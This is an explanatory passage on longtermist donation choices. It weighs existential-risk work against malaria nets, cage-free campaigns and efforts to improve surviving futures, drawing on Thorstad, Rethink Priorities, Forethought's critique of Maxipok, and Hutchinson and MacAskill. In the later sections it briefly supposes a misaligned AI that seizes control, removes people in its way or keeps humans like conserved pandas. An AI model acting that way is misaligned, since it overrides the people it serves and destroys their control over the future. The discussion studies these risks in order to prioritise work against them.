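Below a credence of about 0.05%, the time of perils accounts for less than half of the value, and below 0.01% she can almost ignore it. But she might also consider even safer futures. If later risk were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, surviving this century would be worth ten times as much, so the scenario would matter equally at a tenth of the credence. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the large values are cancelled only if the probability of a future falls in proportion to its value, and that anyone with some doubt that it does will still find high expected stakes.

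Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that such probabilities need evidence. On the strongest versions of the hypothesis, risk is now 10–20%, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10<sup>-15</sup>. He points out that anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

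In the comments, Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before they see the evidence, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell finds it far-fetched to be confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead making a similar point, that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

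Neither side has a measurement, but the carols are a poor comparison. People have strong reasons to want a low risk of extinction and to work for it, but no similar reason to bring about endless carols. Milder versions of the hypothesis also need less evidence. If the donor has a 10% credence that later risk will fall to 1% per century, her cut is worth about 0.3v, three times the constant-risk figure. This result is much smaller than 200v but more secure.

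A credence of 1% is not unusually small, since people insure their houses against less likely events. The chance that one donor's money prevents a catastrophe can be far smaller. If $1 billion lowers existential risk by 10<sup>-5</sup>, then a $10 million gift lowers it by about 10<sup>-7</sup>. Multiplied by a 1% credence in the time of perils, this gives a one-in-a-billion chance of securing the long future that makes up most of the value. Some thinkers would ignore odds that low. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested disregarding probabilities around 10<sup>-5</sup>, and the mathematician Émile Borel around 10<sup>-6</sup>, while the philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup>. The donor's chance is below the first two limits but above Monton's. She might also reasonably judge her gift as part of everyone's spending on the problem, which has a much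 better chance of success.

Each further doubt lowers the figure again. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 200v also depends on a claim about future population to which she gives a credence of 1%. The time of perils then contributes 0.01 × 0.01 × 200v = 0.02v, less than the 0.1v she would get from constant risk. Thorstad's strongest point against the reply is that it can save the case from one serious doubt, but a few such doubts together reduce even a very large value to a small one.

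### How the ranking shifts with growth and attitudes to risk

Two pieces of work from Rethink Priorities test many combinations of assumptions. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, combines four patterns of extinction risk with five patterns of growth in value. The figures below are for an action that cuts risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, and their unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

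| | Value stays constant | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Gradually falling risk | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

Growth with the cube of time could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions. The highest value in the table is about 110 million times the lowest, and neither assumption produces this difference alone. Assuming a single dangerous period raises the value about 18-fold if each year stays equally valuable, but about 160,000-fold with cubic growth, because growth adds much value only if humanity survives for a long time. Adding a second dangerous period later removes only about a fifth of the value.

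The value of an action also depends on how long it keeps risk down. If there is only one dangerous period, extending the effect from five years to fifty raises the value almost tenfold. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last longer than fifty years, because political or technological change weakens them or someone else would have taken the same step anyway.

Rethink Priorities also compared existential risk work with other causes over a much shorter period. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) presents an analysis by Laura Duffy that covers only the next three generations, or 120 to 180 years, and assumes the population stays at about its present size. The main variable is how many basis points (0.01% each) of risk a project removes per billion dollars. In surveys, existential risk researchers typically gave figures between 0.1 and 10 for an effective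 project.

Projects that remove less than about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars came out about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Projects that remove many more came out 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as the foundation, and only about 100 times even under the most favourable assumptions. Campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as existential risk work in every scenario that Clatterbuck considers plausible. That result relies on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer compared with humans, but the campaigns stayed competitive in most scenarios with lower estimates. A donor who compares existential risk work only with bed nets may therefore overlook the strongest present-day alternative.

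The ranking also depends on the donor's attitude to risk, and a "risk-averse" donor could favour either cause. Clatterbuck describes a donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, which gives her more reason to work on preventing extinction than an expected-value calculation would. Existential risk work is a poor fit for a donor who mainly wants her own money to make a difference, because it will probably change nothing and might make matters worse. A donor who dislikes unknown probabilities will also tend to prefer global health, where researchers have tested the programmes.

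These attitudes also matter when choosing between projects within existential risk. Clatterbuck speculates that protective equipment and air filters would do well under all three attitudes. They are unlikely to cause a pandemic, their effects are fairly predictable, and they help even if no extinction-level disease appears. Searching for dangerous viruses could have a higher expected value, but the findings could also help someone start a pandemic.

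### If only people alive now count

A donor who gives no weight to future people values preventing extinction because it saves the people alive today, about eight billion. That benefit doesn't depend on how long humanity would last afterwards, so she can ignore later risk. The level of risk this century no longer cancels out of the calculation, so a higher estimate makes the work more valuable.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $1 billion spent on reducing AI risk lowers it by 10<sup>-5</sup>, which saves roughly 80,000 present lives in expectation, at about $12,500 each. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes. If the donor keeps the second assumption but accepts Ord's one in ten chance of catastrophe, the cost falls to about $125 per life.

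| Work | Estimate of risk this century | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | $12,500 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 in 10 (Ord) | $125 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 22,000 (Greaves and MacAskill) | $69 million |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 30 (Ord) | $94,000 |
| Bed nets | – | $4,000 |

The pandemic figures use the $250 billion programme, which Greaves and MacAskill describe as a very conservative case because of its high cost and broad aims. The figures also leave out the lives the programme would save in smaller pandemics. But the calculation overstates the benefits of all existential risk work, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

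The researchers' range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars gives the same spread for existential risk work in general, from $12,500 down to $125 per present life. Such work costs less per present life than nets if it removes more than about 0.3 basis points of risk per billion. But the range describes projects that succeed. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that any effect is good, so its chance of helping is 11%. Even if harmful effects are counted as zero, a successful project would have to remove nearly 3 basis points per billion to match nets. The first projects that donors fund may reach that level, but later ones will be less likely to as the cheapest ways to reduce risk run out.

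Concern for people alive today can therefore be enough to justify AI work for a donor who accepts Ord's estimate and believes that a billion dollars can still remove 1% of the danger. If she accepts only Greaves and MacAskill's lower figure, she should buy nets instead.

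## Preventing catastrophe or improving the futures that avoid it

Alternatives to existential risk work include both buying malaria nets and trying to improve the far future in the cases where no catastrophe happens. A donor who cares about the far future might pay for research on what legal rights conscious computer programs should have, or press for treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Neither project makes extinction much less likely, but either could affect how people live for a very long time.

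### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A donor who follows Maxipok ranks projects only by how much they raise this probability, so she rates two projects that raise it equally as equal, even if one would also create a much better society.

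Longtermism doesn't imply this rule, because an action can affect the far future without changing the risk of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the option of preventing extinction from that of influencing which lasting state humanity ends up in if it survives.

The research organisation Forethought's essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok on this ground. Its main examples are lock-ins, events that make values, institutions or a distribution of power effectively permanent. Founding a world government or dividing other star systems among settlers could be a lock-in. A donor could try to postpone such a decision until people understand it better, or to influence what they decide. The argument depends on the effects lasting for most of the future, which some people doubt.

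To get from longtermism to Maxipok, a donor must also believe that improving the futures that avoid catastrophe can achieve little compared with making catastrophe less likely.

### Splitting the gain from an action

Forethought compares each action with a baseline in which the donor wastes her money, using these symbols:

- x is the action and b is the baseline.
- C is an existential catastrophe, and ¬C means that none happens.
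- V is the value of the future.
- P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of ¬C if she takes the action, and P<sub>b</sub> is the same probability under the baseline.
- K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of V if she takes the action and no catastrophe happens, and K<sub>b</sub> is the same quantity under the baseline.

A catastrophe has a value of zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) stipulates this for extinction, and gives the best feasible futures a value of 1. The action's expected value is then P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> and the baseline's is P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>. Adding and subtracting P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>b</sub> splits the difference into two parts:

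P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

Forethought calls (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> the existential impact, which is the gain from changing the probability of catastrophe. It calls P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>) the trajectory impact, which is the gain from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

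Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is harmless if all catastrophes are equally bad, because the donor can measure every other outcome from that point. But if she could make a permanent tyranny less cruel without making it less likely, neither P nor K would change, so the formula would give her project a score of zero.

### The world government case

Forethought tests Maxipok on an imagined future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. If governments formed a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1% to 0%. But the world government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

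If we ignore all other risks and say the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without a world government, then P<sub>b</sub> = 0.99, P<sub>x</sub> = 1, K<sub>b</sub> = 1 and K<sub>x</sub> = 0.95.

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 − 0.99 | −0.04 |

Anyone who follows Maxipok has to support the world government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future. It would be worth forming only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1%, or if it reduced that value by 5% but removed a risk of more than 5%.

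The result also depends on later risk. Suppose terrorists would pose the same 1% risk in every later century and a world government would remove it each time. Without a world government, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries would be 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.94. This is below 0.95, so the world government would be the better choice if most of the future's value lies further ahead. Anyone making a real decision of this kind would have to estimate how long the danger would otherwise last.

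The split into two parts is not unique. The world government changes the probability of survival by 0.01 and the value of survival by −0.05, and the total gain has three pieces:

- the change in probability alone: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- the change in value alone: 0.99 × −0.05 = −0.0495
- the joint term, which needs both changes: 0.01 × −0.05 = −0.0005

The joint term is the value lost in the extra 1% of cases, where humanity survives only because of the world government. Forethought's formula counts it in the trajectory impact, which is therefore −0.05. The donor could equally write the gain as (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>x</sub> + P<sub>b</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>). This counts the joint term in the existential impact instead, so the existential impact is +0.0095 and the trajectory impact is −0.0495. The total is −0.04 with either formula.

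The choice of formula hardly matters here, but it can when both changes are large. In an invented example, an action raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 1 and the value of survival from 0.2 to 0.4. The total gain is 0.3, and each of the three pieces is 0.1. Trajectory impact is twice existential impact under Forethought's formula, but half of it under the other. A donor should therefore compare projects by their total gain, and use the parts only to see where that gain comes from.

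### Dichotomy

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when many roughly equally plausible scenarios lie along a continuous range. Forethought turns this condition into a claim called Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster around two values, one close to zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and no action can move the future outside these clusters.

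Forethought also states Maxipok more precisely. In the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible total gain might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Forethought accepts that this version of Maxipok follows from Dichotomy plus two assumptions: people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the difference between clusters.

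Much depends on the word "meaningfully". If all good futures were worth between 0.999 and 1, a project certain to raise the future from the bottom of this range to the top would gain about 0.001. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers existential risk by 10<sup>-5</sup>, a gain of about 0.00001, which is a hundred times smaller. Maxipok therefore holds only if the reductions in risk that people can achieve are also large compared with the spread of values among good futures.

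Dichotomy is the claim that the future would end up in one of two clusters. It looks doubtful at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. Forethought considers three arguments for it.

### Whether surviving societies become near-best

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought takes this to mean that a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. It compares such a society to an object near a planet, which either escapes or falls in. If people keep learning what is right and acting on it, where they started will eventually stop mattering.

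People may fail to learn what is good or fail to act on it. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in order to keep their present aims. In other cases, earlier decisions might prevent people from acting on what they have learned. Cultural evolution could also push every society towards one form, good or bad, but Forethought expects future people to understand such pressures well enough to work together to resist them.

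A more detailed argument for convergence is that extremely rich people would spend almost everything on moral aims, even if they cared about them only slightly. In this argument, a person's preferences are U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims. The benefit f(x) levels off as x rises, while g(y) keeps growing roughly in proportion to y. For example, a tenth house adds little to its owner's comfort, but a tenth hospital may help as many patients as the first.

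Forethought replies that some selfish desires don't level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible. The desire to be the richest person alive levels off for anyone who becomes the richest, but when many people share it, they can compete without limit. Moral spending can also go to mistaken aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the essay, defends a different kind of convergence, among people who want to do whatever is morally right rather than advance a particular cause such as helping chickens. If these people pool their evidence, their moral beliefs should become more alike, and so should the futures they create, whether or not those beliefs are correct. But this only works if people with this motive are in control, which nothing guarantees.

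### Whether value has a ceiling

Good futures would also cluster in value if value had an upper limit. On one such view, the value of an outcome is V = f(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>), where v<sub>i</sub> is the wellbeing of person i and f rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. The function tanh, one of Forethought's examples, has a ceiling of 1. Two units of total wellbeing give a value of 0.964 and three units give 0.995, so 50% more wellbeing adds only about 3% more value. If ordinary good futures are already this close to the ceiling, almost any future without a catastrophe is near-best.

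The idea has some intuitive support. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with very little suffering and a restored natural world. It seems wrong to give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also means that a donor never has to make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

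However, the ceiling has to lie within a narrow range. If it is too high, most futures fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the present world is already close to it and a long future adds little. The view also makes today's best action depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were, because their wellbeing counts towards the same total. If that total is already very large, anything humans do moves the world along a short, almost straight piece of the curve, so a donor who believes in the ceiling would act much like one who doesn't.

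Forethought also objects that badness seems to have no limit. If beings in excruciating pain filled the solar system, ten times as many would plausibly be ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary widely in value instead of clustering near zero, and making one less terrible could be the best thing a donor could do.

There are also about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If the happiness of one solar system already comes close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who gives this worst future more than a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance must then conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, which does not help to defend Maxipok.

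A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future will contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, since people could choose to end them. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. Such suffering alone seems more likely than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, and some beings might be unable to end their own lives.

### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

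The remaining argument, which assumes neither convergence nor a ceiling, is about what Forethought calls "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates pleasure most efficiently. The near-best uses of resources may be, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other beneficial uses that future people are likely to choose. If so, a civilisation that didn't produce valorium would get almost none of the possible value, and its future would be close in value to a catastrophe.

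An argument for this claim should consider the uses of matter that people are likely to choose. Forethought warns that it is weak to argue from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost none of them is a working car either, yet General Motors makes working cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly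 better than eating ice cream.

A thought experiment gives some evidence against very large differences in how good experiences can be. The choice is between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years is in effect judging the best possible experience to be less than about 1,200 times as good as the best experiences of their life. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and evolution did not shape humans to have it. Forethought is agnostic about this argument.

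### Divided resources and uncertainty

Two further objections apply however someone argues for Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If groups with 30% of the resources produce valorium and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of the value that was possible. With different shares, a future could fall anywhere between almost no value and the most possible. A donor who slightly increased the influence of better values before people settled space could therefore slightly improve the expected future without preventing any catastrophe. If value has a ceiling, the future might come close to it even if only a small share of resources is used well, but only if the other groups don't create suffering.

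A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that division could support Dichotomy if there are very many groups. In an invented example, a million groups each have an independent 10% chance of making the best use of an equal share. Almost every future without a catastrophe then achieves very close to 10% of the possible value, so surviving until the division matters most.

But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change how good the futures in that cluster are. If someone raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, all those futures would become a tenth better. The commenter expects the average to be hard to influence, so the disagreement is now about how much anyone can change it.

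Forethought's other general objection is based on uncertainty. A donor who is 90% confident in Dichotomy still has a 10% credence in views that allow many futures of middling value. When she averages over all these views, the values of possible futures no longer fall into two clean clusters.

A defender could answer that the best futures are far better if Dichotomy is true, so those cases should dominate the calculation. Forethought agrees that some ways of comparing moral theories have this result for the valorium argument. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme theories. If a donor favours a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, she must also consider theories on which the ratio is 100,000 or ten billion. Unless her credence falls at least as fast as the ratio rises, the most extreme theory she considers will dominate.

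If she is 90% confident in Dichotomy, she should value a project to improve surviving futures at roughly a tenth of what it would be worth if Dichotomy were false. That could still be more than the value of spending the same money on reducing risk.

### Where a defender of Maxipok can resist

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about Maxipok before, argues that Forethought attacks too strict a version of it. In replies to *Against Maxipok*, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he says that asking whether Maxipok is false is a "type error". He argues that Bostrom described it as at best a rule of thumb, and that people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules.

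The world government case is one example of a bad answer, and doesn't show how common such cases are. Forethought instead suggests working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt objects that Forethought never directly argues that pursuing its suggestions would do more good than following Maxipok. This criticism is fair, because Forethought names promising areas, including the rights of digital beings and the governance of space, but does not estimate what a grant in any of them would achieve.

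He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. They would then count as existential catastrophes, which a donor following Maxipok would already try to prevent. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good with its half and one that doesn't.

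How well this defence works depends on how much value an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. On a scale where the best feasible futures are worth 100%, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* counts a future as near zero only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose a lock-in would leave us with a future worth 5%. Preventing it would count as existential impact for Cotton-Barratt and as trajectory impact for Forethought, although it would do the same amount of good.

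The forum discussion *How likely do you think it is* quotes a definition of existential catastrophe with a deliberately vague threshold, requiring only that "very little remains" of humanity's potential. One can defend Maxipok by setting the threshold higher, so that more outcomes count as catastrophes, but following the rule would then mean pursuing many of the projects that Forethought wanted to add.

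The two sides are also close on what to aim for. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt accepts that possible futures are roughly dichotomous. He argues that a great future requires many correct decisions, which people are very unlikely to make by chance. He concludes that great futures come from a process that keeps making good decisions, and that such a process will get most things right.

He still adds a second target to Maxipok, "good reflective governance", meaning a society that reasons well enough, from a good enough starting point, to reach something great. He is sceptical of most other attempts at lasting change, because they could stop later generations from reconsidering. A donor who agreed could fund better ways for societies to reason and cooperate, but would avoid trying to make any particular policy permanent.

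Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide.

### Survival and flourishing as separate factors

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an earlier series of essays, makes a similar split with a simpler formula, in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The formula leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, on the assumption that none of the actions being compared changes it.

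Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all existential risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while perfecting every surviving future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

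The comparison depends on the estimates and on how the donor measures progress. The third column of the table below compares raising F by one percentage point with raising S by the same amount. The last column compares removing 1% of the shortfall in F with removing 1% of the risk.

| S | F | Value of one point of F relative to one point of S | Value of closing 1% of the gap in F relative to 1% of the gap in S |
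|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The figures in the last column are larger because F is further from 100% than S is. With S at 80% and F at 10%, closing 1% of each gap raises F by 0.9 percentage points and S by 0.2. Forethought prefers this measure, but it is useful to a donor only if her money would close similar proportions of the two gaps.

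The factors may also be linked. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* describes two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, flourishing is 19% and existential risk is 2%, while in the badly run world flourishing is 1% and risk is 38%. If a donor's project prevents a catastrophe, she has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, because most catastrophes happen there. The future she has saved is then worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, instead of 10%. This makes survival work about a fifth as valuable as it first appears.

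Higher risk could also be linked to better futures. If computers can achieve far more with each calculation than people now expect, an AI takeover is more likely, but the best possible future is also better. Forethought thinks the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, but calls the matter debatable.

Forethought estimates that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as existential risk, and guesses that it is also 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people want to avoid dying, and the value the US government usually places on a life implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country being killed. Few people feel similar urgency about how their descendants will use distant star systems.

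Forethought's third guess is that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning the same effort makes less progress. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment by itself, but rules for space or the treatment of AI systems usually require governments to agree. Early work may also become irrelevant or come too late if AI advances quickly. But Forethought notes that work on AI takeover once seemed just as hopeless, and became more tractable as researchers founded organisations and worked out what to do.

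If lower tractability cancels out greater neglectedness, as Forethought suggests, these figures imply that work on flourishing is about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought claims only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". This caution is justified, because combining the ends of Forethought's ranges gives anything from about a fifth to about 98,000 times the value of work on survival.

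Many projects also affect both survival and the value of the future, which is why Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the choice between them in *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a forum debate on the subject. He also classed AI risk as almost entirely about the value of the future if "we" survive, because AI systems would carry on even if all humans died. By contrast, *Better Futures* counts an AI takeover that leaves almost nothing of value as a failure to survive.

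MacAskill had used a different division in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, which defines the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Under that division, a permanent dystopia mainly lowers the average, so preventing one counts as improving the future's trajectory. A donor comparing estimates for "survival" therefore has to check which outcomes each estimate includes.

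She can then work out how much a project on flourishing would have to achieve to match spending on AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $10 million for AI safety lowers existential risk by about 10<sup>-7</sup>. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a flourishing project with the same budget would have to raise F by an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. Existential risk researchers have at least given survey estimates of what a billion dollars achieves, but for flourishing she has little beyond Forethought's guess about tractability. MacAskill advises finding out how tractable the work is, and she could spend a small part of her $10 million on that before committing the rest.

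## Human extinction or other permanent catastrophes

Suppose the donor has decided to spend her $10 million on preventing existential catastrophe. She could fund protective equipment against engineered pandemics, research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), or efforts to stop a few people from using AI to take permanent control of the world. All three reduce existential risk, but they address different catastrophes, most of which leave survivors of some kind.

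| Catastrophe | Do humans die out? | Does all intelligent life from Earth die out? | Main work against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | Yes, unless another intelligent species evolves | Biodefence |
| AI takeover that kills everyone | Yes | No, if the AI counts as intelligent life | AI alignment |
| AI takeover that leaves people alive | No | No | AI alignment |
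| Permanent human dictatorship | No | No | Preventing concentration of power |
| Collapse without recovery | Not at first | Not at first | Biodefence, preventing nuclear war |

The table has two columns for extinction because people use the word in two senses. MacAskill separates human extinction, which leaves no humans or descendants of humans, from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life that began on Earth. Forethought describes an existential catastrophe that involves neither. In it, an AI takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves Homo sapiens as people have conserved giant pandas.

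The choice of target can give the donor no reason to fund a whole field of work. Forethought points out that if she cares only whether the civilisation that humans started survives, whoever runs it, she has no reason to fund AI alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority. An AI that took over would continue that civilisation. She would still have reason to fund biodefence. If she wants humans to survive, alignment matters to the extent that a takeover would kill everyone. Preventing a dictatorship becomes a main aim only if she also counts permanent catastrophes that leave humans alive.

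### Why extinction might come first

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives a reason for longtermists to concentrate on extinction. It is extremely hard to do anything today that predictably affects the world in trillions of years, because later events cancel most effects, often within a few years. Extinction seems to be an exception because nobody can reverse it. If a donor saves humanity from dying out in the next decade, everything humanity does afterwards depends on her action.

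This reasoning favours work to prevent biological weapons that AI helps to create. It also favours work on misaligned AI over work on people misusing AI. Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that killed most people, but a misaligned AI might deliberately remove anyone in its way. Human rulers, by contrast, usually find other humans useful. Some projects help with both misalignment and misuse. A pause in AI development would give people more time to prepare, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could expose either danger.

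Yet Hutchinson had noticed longtermists moving in the other direction, from extinction towards extreme concentration of power. The post, published in May 2026, gives three changes in the world that might justify this:

- Alignment looked more promising than some people had expected. AI systems could often work out what a person wanted from a short, vague prompt, partly because training on human language gave them human concepts. More people were also working on the problem, so one more might add less.
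- AI progress had been continuous and fairly fast. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to seize control of it, and if progress were very slow, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few people have time to make plans before governments can respond.
- The US federal government seemed unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

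Hutchinson also suspected that the shift had causes that don't justify it. The turmoil on OpenAI's board had made the pursuit of power at AI companies vivid, and American politics had become more tribal. Many people who don't share longtermist values find concentrated power more plausible than extinction, so longtermists who work with them have an incentive to emphasise it. Tobias Häberli, a commenter, agreed that priorities had shifted but thought the focus on extinction two or three years earlier had been unusually strong. Part of the shift may therefore be a return to an older balance. Hutchinson decided to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority, but worried that this was partly deference to the general mood.

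### MacAskill's estimates

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with two probabilities:

- less than 1% for an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars
- more than 50% for an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth

The low figure depends on what MacAskill expects to happen after a disaster. If an AI disempowered humanity, he expects that it would settle space itself. If a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He therefore sees AI safety as a matter of who guides the future rather than whether civilisation continues.

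He also thinks humans would probably survive an AI takeover until at least 2100, with a chance of perhaps 80% or more. Current civilisation uses about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, so keeping some people alive would take almost none of the resources available to an AI. A slight motive, such as nostalgia, a promise or scientific curiosity, would be enough, even if only a small share of AI systems had it. Another commenter disagreed and found the arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction "quite compelling".

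MacAskill's claim about evolution matters most for biodefence. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned the claim in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025). Mogensen finds it plausible that evolution would rarely produce a technological culture that builds on itself as ours does. If so, a pandemic that killed all humans could end intelligent life on Earth for good.

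Suppose Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is the chance that one kills everyone this century. The chance of total extinction from pandemics is then 3.3% multiplied by the probability that no other technological species evolves. If that probability is 90%, the result is 3%. The probability would have to be under 30% for the result to fall below MacAskill's 1%.

In the same discussion, in March 2025, MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for total extinction this century at 1–5%. Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill, put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%. Neither offered a calculation, so these figures are best read as rough judgements.

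MacAskill's two probabilities also aren't enough to determine which work is better, because the events differ in how much value is at stake. A 1% chance of losing the whole future reduces its expected value by 1%, and so does a 50% chance of an event that makes the future 2% worse. If that event makes the future 20% worse instead, the expected loss is ten times as large. MacAskill accepts that people often can't foresee the long-run effects of events. This lowers the probability of an event with a predictable long-run effect, but he thinks the probability is still high enough for his argument.

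He separately argues that work to prevent people from using AI to concentrate power is neglected. He estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into this work. A donor could therefore think that AI takeover is the larger danger and still give her next dollar to preventing concentration of power.

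### Whether other effects can last

Forethought rejects what it calls "persistence skepticism", the view that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. It considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describes two main ways lock-in could happen.

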